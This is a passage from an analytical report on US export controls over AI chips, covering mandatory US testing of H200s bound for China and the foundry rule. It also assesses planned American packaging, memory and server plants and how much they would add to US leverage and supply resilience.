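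This procedure gives the memory seller, usually a South Korean company, physical custody of the finished chips, and the chips need not pass through the United States. American officials depend on Samsung or SK Hynix to count the chips correctly and report what they find.

### Testing H200s on American soil

The Bureau of Industry and Security has required some chips bound for China to stop in the United States. Under its January 2026 policy, it reviews license applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, at about 15,800 and 4,800, while AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000.

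The testing must take place in US customs territory. The laboratory must have its headquarters there, have no controlling Chinese owner and hold no stake in any party to the sale. Before each shipment leaves, the laboratory must confirm the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed. It can test a sample instead of every chip, but it must choose the sample itself, which makes it harder for a seller to hide more powerful chips in the batch.

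BIS would still presume denial if Nvidia applied to ship H200s directly from a packaging plant in Taiwan to a customer in Shanghai. The chips have to pass through the United States first, which gives it physical custody of finished accelerators made entirely in Asia. The United States doesn't need a fab or a packaging plant to do this, because it can withhold a licence and Nvidia wants to sell to China.

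Besides providing accurate specifications, applicants must show that the exports will not delay orders from American customers or take up foundry capacity needed for them. The total processing performance of a product shipped to China is limited to 50% of what the seller has shipped of the same product for use in the United States. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, for instance, Chinese customers could receive 200,000. The foundry condition does not mention packaging capacity, which was the tighter constraint in 2026, but the requirement not to delay American orders would presumably cover a shortage of CoWoS lines.

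The seller must also describe the security of the Chinese data centre and list certain remote users, including any with headquarters in China or Russia. The laboratory does not check these statements. It can confirm that a chip is an H200 and not something faster, but not whether the named customer will keep it. In the Super Micro case, the servers apparently matched their papers, but their stated destination was false.

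BIS says the laboratories must be independent so that their results are unbiased, but it gives no separate reason for requiring the tests to take place in the United States. A tariff introduced at the same time may be part of the explanation. On 14 January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on a narrow range of advanced chips, including the H200 and the MI325X. Chips imported for American data centres and several other domestic uses were exempt, but an H200 that entered the country only for testing on its way to China was not.

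Trump had said in December 2025 that the United States would take 25% of the money from H200 sales to China. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, so a direct charge on those sales could have been challenged in court. The testing requirement brings the chips into American customs territory, where the government can collect a 25% import duty instead. On a chip with a declared value of $30,000, the duty would be $7,500. Importers can often reclaim duties on goods they re-export, so the arrangement raises money only if the government denies that refund.

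It is unclear how many Taiwan-packaged H200s have passed through the United States in this way. Any that Nvidia sold to China under the case-by-case policy should have, because the licence depended on it. But a licence does not prove that a shipment took place, since the customer may cancel or China may block the import. Ordinary trade statistics would not be enough to determine the number either.

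### What was in force in December 2026

BIS issued the foundry rule and the AI Diffusion Rule separately, but within days of each other, and made them interdependent. The foundry rule's presumption classified a chip as 3A090.a, and the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send such chips anywhere in the world. Without that requirement, it matters much less whether a foundry can overcome the presumption.

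BIS left foundries in doubt when it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the confusion lasted more than a year. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, wrote a letter urging the government to enforce the foundry rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, he complained that it was unclear whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the prescribed checks. The same article reports that the administration had announced it would not enforce the foundry rule. The May announcement actually concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, and the mistake shows how easily people in the industry could misunderstand which rule was still in force.

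The November 2026 rule removed most of the doubt about whether the presumption still applied, since BIS would have had no reason to tighten a presumption it considered void. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also kept License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing. For chips in 3A090.a, the foundry rule had limited that exception to products of approved and authorized designers. The HBM controls predate the AI Diffusion Rule and did not depend on it, and the November rule's summary does not mention any change to them or to the policy on H200s. The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still revise it.

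The end of the worldwide licence requirement has left a gap. Suppose Chinese investors secretly control a design company in Japan that is neither approved nor authorized. TSMC makes the company's dies in Taiwan and sends them to a Taiwanese packager, and nobody overcomes the presumption. TSMC must treat the dies as controlled AI chips, but shipments within Taiwan and to Japanese companies in Japan ordinarily need no licence. TSMC would need one if the design company's ultimate parent were in China, but it would first have to discover that. Under BIS's original requirement, TSMC would have had to apply for a licence because the transistor count was missing, and officials in Washington could then have looked into who owned the design company.

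No compliance results for the foundry rule appear to be public. The quarterly reports go to BIS, and the rule does not provide for publishing even their totals. When it issued the rule, BIS expected 375 more licence applications a year and about 1,700 submissions connected with the exemptions. Those figures estimate paperwork under a system with worldwide licensing and do not show how many chips foundries have held back or how often a packager's count has exposed a false description. Moolenaar's letter suggests that, nineteen months after the rule took effect, even the chairman of the responsible House committee could not tell whether foundries were following it.

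## Construction plans for packaging, memory and servers in the US

BIS would depend less on foreign companies and governments to check AI chips if more of the finishing work took place in the United States. Companies have announced US sites for every major step between the wafer and the server. But in December 2026 most of the packaging and memory plants were still under construction or only planned, so the evidence is mostly promises about dates, floor space and spending. Amkor made its first promise in 2023, early enough to compare it with what happened.

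### Amkor's plant in Peoria

Amkor is the largest OSAT company headquartered in the United States. In November 2023 it announced a packaging and test plant in Peoria, north-west of Phoenix and close to TSMC's fab. It planned to spend about $2 billion and have the first phase ready for production between late 2025 and late 2026.

In August 2025 Amkor was still choosing where to build. It replaced its original plot with a larger one elsewhere in Peoria and broke ground there that October. The trade publication Manufacturing Dive reported a new plan for a $7 billion campus in two phases, with construction finished in mid-2027 and production starting in early 2028. Production would therefore start more than two years after the earliest date in the 2023 plan and a little over a year after the latest. Slow building does not fully explain the delay, because Amkor was by then planning a much bigger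 plant. Under the new schedule, anyone who had relied on the 2023 plan for packaging capacity in 2026 would have none from the Peoria plant that year.

In September 2026 Amkor (2026) raised its planned investment again, from $7 billion to about $12 billion. It said that customers' commitments had exceeded the 33,000 square metres of cleanroom in the first phase, and that a second phase would add 60,000. The $7 billion plan already included two phases and 750,000 square feet of cleanroom (about 70,000 square metres), so the total grew by about 23,000 square metres, or a third, while planned spending grew by 71%. More expensive equipment or higher building costs may explain why spending grew faster.

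Amkor expects to start building the second phase in late 2027 and complete it by the end of 2029. If the gap between completion and production is the same as planned for the first phase, the second phase will start packaging chips around the middle of 2030.

Amkor will need outside money to build its Arizona campus. It expected to spend $2.5 billion to $3 billion on capital projects across the whole company in 2026 (Amkor, 2026), and at that rate the $12 billion plan for the campus equals at least four years of spending. The $407 million CHIPS Act grant covers 6% of the earlier $7 billion plan but only 3% of the $12 billion one.

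Amkor could also benefit from a federal tax credit for chip plants, which Congress raised in 2025 to 35% of qualifying investment. If $5 billion of Amkor's spending qualified, the credit would be $1.75 billion, more than four times the grant. But as enacted in 2025, the credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. The second phase would miss that deadline unless Congress extended it or the tax authorities treated the phase as part of a project already under way.

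Floor space is also a poor guide to how many AI accelerators Amkor's plant will package. Apple will be its first and largest customer, according to Manufacturing Dive, and Nvidia will be another. Apple's phone processors don't need CoWoS or HBM, so the plant could open on time and fill its first lines but still package few AI chips.

### How TSMC and Amkor may divide the work

In 2024, TSMC began planning to use the Peoria plant. In TSMC's announcement of the partnership, Amkor's chief executive described a combined packaging and test service for chips made in the United States. The two companies signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). TrendForce, citing the trade publication ESM China, expects Amkor to become TSMC's key US packaging partner and to handle high-end chips.

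A ten-year agreement is better evidence than a groundbreaking ceremony because Amkor can order equipment and borrow money based on it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much volume TSMC has committed to buy.

DQIndia's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production* cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC's American plants will at first do only the chip-on-wafer stage of CoWoS, which joins the dies and memory to the interposer, and will leave the substrate stage to Amkor.

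If so, Amkor's plant alone could not finish a Phoenix die. Until TSMC opened its own packaging plant in Arizona, the die would have to be flown to Taiwan, mounted on an interposer with its memory, and flown back for Amkor to attach to a substrate. American officials would gain physical custody of a nearly complete accelerator, but Taiwan could still stop production at the first stage. Amkor might avoid this by doing both stages in Peoria. Nvidia already credits Amkor with part of the CoWoS work elsewhere, and in 2024 Amkor and TSMC mentioned CoWoS as a possible process for Arizona.

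### TSMC's packaging plants

TSMC added two Arizona packaging plants to its plans in March 2025, when it raised its intended investment in the state to $165 billion. That September, TrendForce (2025) relayed a Taiwanese report that TSMC was preparing the sites and would start construction in the second half of 2026 and production by 2028.

In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company was applying for permits to build the first plant (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Nellis and Cherney reported for Reuters that construction had begun by April. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, told them that TSMC still aimed to have CoWoS and 3D-IC, which stacks dies, in Arizona "before 2029".

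Taken literally, Zhang's target is the end of 2028, the same as in the earlier report. Later articles give it as "by 2029", which makes the plan look a year late. Construction started slightly sooner than the earlier report predicted. TSMC is therefore on schedule so far, though a plant in its first year of construction has had little time to fall behind.

Reaching large volumes will take longer. Wei said on TSMC's April 2026 call that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. On that schedule, a packaging plant started that month would be ready between spring 2028 and spring 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031. A packaging plant is simpler than a wafer fab, so it may take less time. Amkor plans to start production a little over two years after breaking ground.

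A fab can take more than a year to reach volume production after its building is finished. TSMC completed the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025, but Chen reported that the company would not start moving equipment in until the fourth quarter of 2026, and volume production is due in the second half of 2027.

The second packaging plant is less certain. DQIndia reports that it will specialise in CoPoS, a process that uses large rectangular panels instead of the round wafers used in CoWoS. In April Wei said that TSMC was building a pilot line for CoPoS and expected production a couple of years later, so the Arizona plant would depend on a process that TSMC has yet to run in volume anywhere.

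It is also unclear how many packaging plants TSMC intends to build. In July 2026 it promised another $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts four more facilities and twelve altogether, without separating fabs from packaging plants. Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) counts ten fabs and two packaging plants, which implies that the new money would add no packaging plants. But TrendForce's *TSMC Boosts Arizona Investment by US$100B, Plans 4 More Fabs* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which a US official suggested the money would fund three fabs and one packaging plant. Wei said on TSMC's July call that it would pay for both fabs and packaging plants, and that he had no firm schedule.

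The ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December 2026 was for TSMC's fifth fab, which will make wafers. The fab will increase how much packaging Arizona needs if its wafers are to stay in the country. President Trump put the investment at $365 billion, and the White House repeated that figure the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). TSMC told Reuters the total was still $265 billion, GeekRadar reports.

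TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan. Wei said in July that it was building thirteen leading-edge and packaging fabs there over the next several years. TSMC is to build three more packaging plants in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, beside two already in mass production, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced wafers will eventually be in Arizona, but it has set no such target for packaging. If Arizona's share of packaging turns out much lower, some wafers made there will still have to leave the US for packaging.

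### Memory from Indiana and Idaho

In April 2024, SK Hynix announced a $3.87 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, where it planned to start producing HBM in the second half of 2028. That December, the Commerce Department awarded the project up to $458 million in grants, about 12% of the cost, and offered up to $500 million in loans.

The Indiana plant will stack and package memory dies, but SK Hynix makes those dies in South Korea. The newest HBM also has a logic die at the bottom of each stack, and SK Hynix has turned to TSMC for it, so a stack from Indiana could need silicon from both South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea would keep nearly all its power to withhold memory, because stopping shipments of dies would idle the Indiana plant, just as stopping shipments of finished stacks would idle a packager in Taiwan.

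Micron plans to make memory dies in the United States. It is building a fab in Boise, Idaho, and expected the first wafers in 2027. Its CHIPS grants come to as much as $6.4 billion, but they also cover sites in New York and Virginia and mostly support ordinary memory. In June 2025 Micron added packaging for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its American plans without giving a date. Until it builds that packaging line, Micron would have to send dies from Boise to Asia to be made into HBM, just as processor dies from Phoenix are sent there for packaging.

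Samsung's change of plans is a reason for caution about undated promises. In April 2024 its proposed complex in Taylor, Texas, included a plant for HBM and advanced packaging. By the time the Commerce Department completed Samsung's award that December, the company had reduced its investment and dropped the plant.

### Intel's packaging and the Texas server plants

Intel's is the only one of the packaging projects with a plant already operating. The company opened an advanced packaging fab in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, in January 2024 after investing $3.5 billion there, and the government later allotted up to $500 million of Intel's CHIPS award for projects in the state. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's unpaid grants into shares, taking a stake of about 10%. The stake is passive and carries no board seat, so it gives the government little direct say over which chips Intel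 packages.

Server assembly has also moved quickly. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that Foxconn would build its AI supercomputers in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth, near Dallas. Both were to start increasing production in twelve to fifteen months, between April and July 2026. Saleem's July 2026 report of a completed Foxconn base and a Wistron assembly line suggests that both companies roughly kept to the schedule, though it does not show how many servers they make. The CHIPS Act's manufacturing grants are for chips and their supplies, so server plants have to rely on other support, such as local tax breaks.

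The table compares these projects. It lists the main imports each site would still need, not every material or machine.

| Production step | US site | Promised date | Status in December 2026 | Still imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS and die stacking | TSMC, Phoenix | Before 2029 | Early construction | HBM, substrates, some equipment |
| Packaging and test, phase 1 | Amkor, Peoria | Early 2028 | Under construction | HBM, substrates, some equipment |
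| Packaging and test, phase 2 | Amkor, Peoria | Complete by end of 2029 | Not started | HBM, substrates, some equipment |
| EMIB packaging | Intel, Rio Rancho | Opened January 2024 | Operating | HBM, substrates |
| HBM stacking | SK Hynix, West Lafayette | Second half of 2028 | Not yet producing | Memory dies, logic dies, some equipment |
| Memory dies | Micron, Boise | 2027 | Under construction | Lithography machines and other equipment |
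| HBM packaging | Micron, site not announced | None | Planned | Depends on where Micron makes the dies |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Houston; Wistron, Fort Worth | Mid-2026 | Assembly lines in place | Accelerators, boards, other components |

Substrates would be among the hardest imports to replace. Most substrates for large processors come from Japan and Taiwan, and nearly all rely on an insulating film from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. Absolics, a subsidiary of the South Korean company SKC, received a $75 million CHIPS award for a plant in Georgia that makes substrates from glass. Packagers would have to redesign and requalify their products to use glass substrates.

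### What each step would add to US leverage

Of the three, packaging would add the most to US control. An accelerator finished in Arizona would first become usable on American territory. The EAR would cover it for that reason alone, wherever its dies came from, and after an export BIS would have a good argument that it was a US-origin item. If a court struck down the foreign direct product rule, a packaging plant would give the government better protection than a fab does.

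For now this legal gain would be small, since the same sales would need a licence either way. Physical custody would bring a more immediate gain, because officials could count finished accelerators, compare them with Nvidia's sales records and test those bound for China without bringing them in from Taiwan. Officials would lose custody when the accelerators left the US, as they did with the servers in the Super Micro case.

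Packaging in Arizona would also give the US government some power to withhold finished chips, provided packagers elsewhere had no spare capacity. More importantly, Taiwan could no longer block all the dies made in Phoenix from becoming accelerators.

SK Hynix's Indiana plant would mainly give the United States physical control of the memory stacks assembled there. The United States could block their export, but South Korea could refuse to send the dies needed to make them. Micron could give the United States real power to withhold memory if it both made and stacked its dies there, because a packager in Taiwan would then depend on US production for its memory. That power would still fall short of South Korea's, since Micron had only 18% of HBM revenue in mid-2026 and would move only part of its production.

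The Texas plants add custody of complete machines but almost no withholding power, because many companies elsewhere can assemble servers.

### Is onshore packaging worth its cost?

The direct grants for packaging are small by the industry's standards. Those for Amkor, SK Hynix and Intel's New Mexico site total up to $1.37 billion. TSMC's $6.6 billion award supports its first three Arizona fabs and dates from 2024, before the company added packaging to its plans there. The tax credit could cost the government much more than the packaging grants.

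Companies also pay the higher cost of operating abroad. On its July 2026 call, TSMC forecast that new overseas fabs would reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. It expected revenue of about $45 billion in the third quarter, so a reduction of two to four points would cost it $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion a quarter. The forecast covers fabs in Japan and Germany as well as Arizona, and TSMC does not give a separate figure for packaging. TSMC can afford the expense with a gross margin of almost 68%, and its customers may pay some of it.

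Subsidising chip packaging in Arizona is an indirect way to keep accelerators away from unauthorised buyers. US law already covers a Blackwell packaged in Taiwan. Enforcement falls short of the law, but an Arizona plant would improve it only for the chips packaged there, while better inspections and checks on buyers would help with chips from every plant. Amkor's grant is roughly twice the BIS budget for fiscal year 2024, which was about $191 million.

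The case is much better if the aim is to keep making AI chips during a crisis over Taiwan. If Arizona could process 10,000 interposer wafers a month (a hypothetical figure, less than 4% of the capacity TSMC plans to have in 2028), it would yield 160,000 Blackwell accelerators a month at sixteen per wafer. That is enough for more than 2,200 of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks. The accelerators would need 320,000 dies, which the Phoenix fab could probably supply by itself if TSMC gave Nvidia enough of the fab's wafers. Newer accelerators are larger, so fewer would fit on each wafer, but the United States would still have a supply of new AI chips when most other countries had none.

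This supply would still depend on allies. The 160,000 accelerators would need 1.28 million HBM stacks a month, mostly from South Korea, along with substrates from Japan. Both can travel by air without passing through Taiwan and would be easier to stockpile than finished accelerators. But a war that closed Taiwan's airspace could also disrupt South Korean and Japanese production.

Making the packaging supply more resilient by moving it onshore could also strengthen US control. Washington might hesitate to punish a Taiwanese packager for breaking US export rules while that company finished most of Nvidia's chips. The threat of punishment would be more credible if Amkor and TSMC had spare packaging lines in Arizona. They are unlikely to have any in normal times, since more than a year before Amkor's plant was due to open, its customers had already committed to more capacity than the first phase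 will provide.

On this evidence, the subsidies are easier to justify as insurance against losing chip supply from Taiwan than as a way to enforce export controls. They will do little for AI before 2028, and their value will depend on how many of the new lines TSMC and Amkor use for accelerators with HBM.
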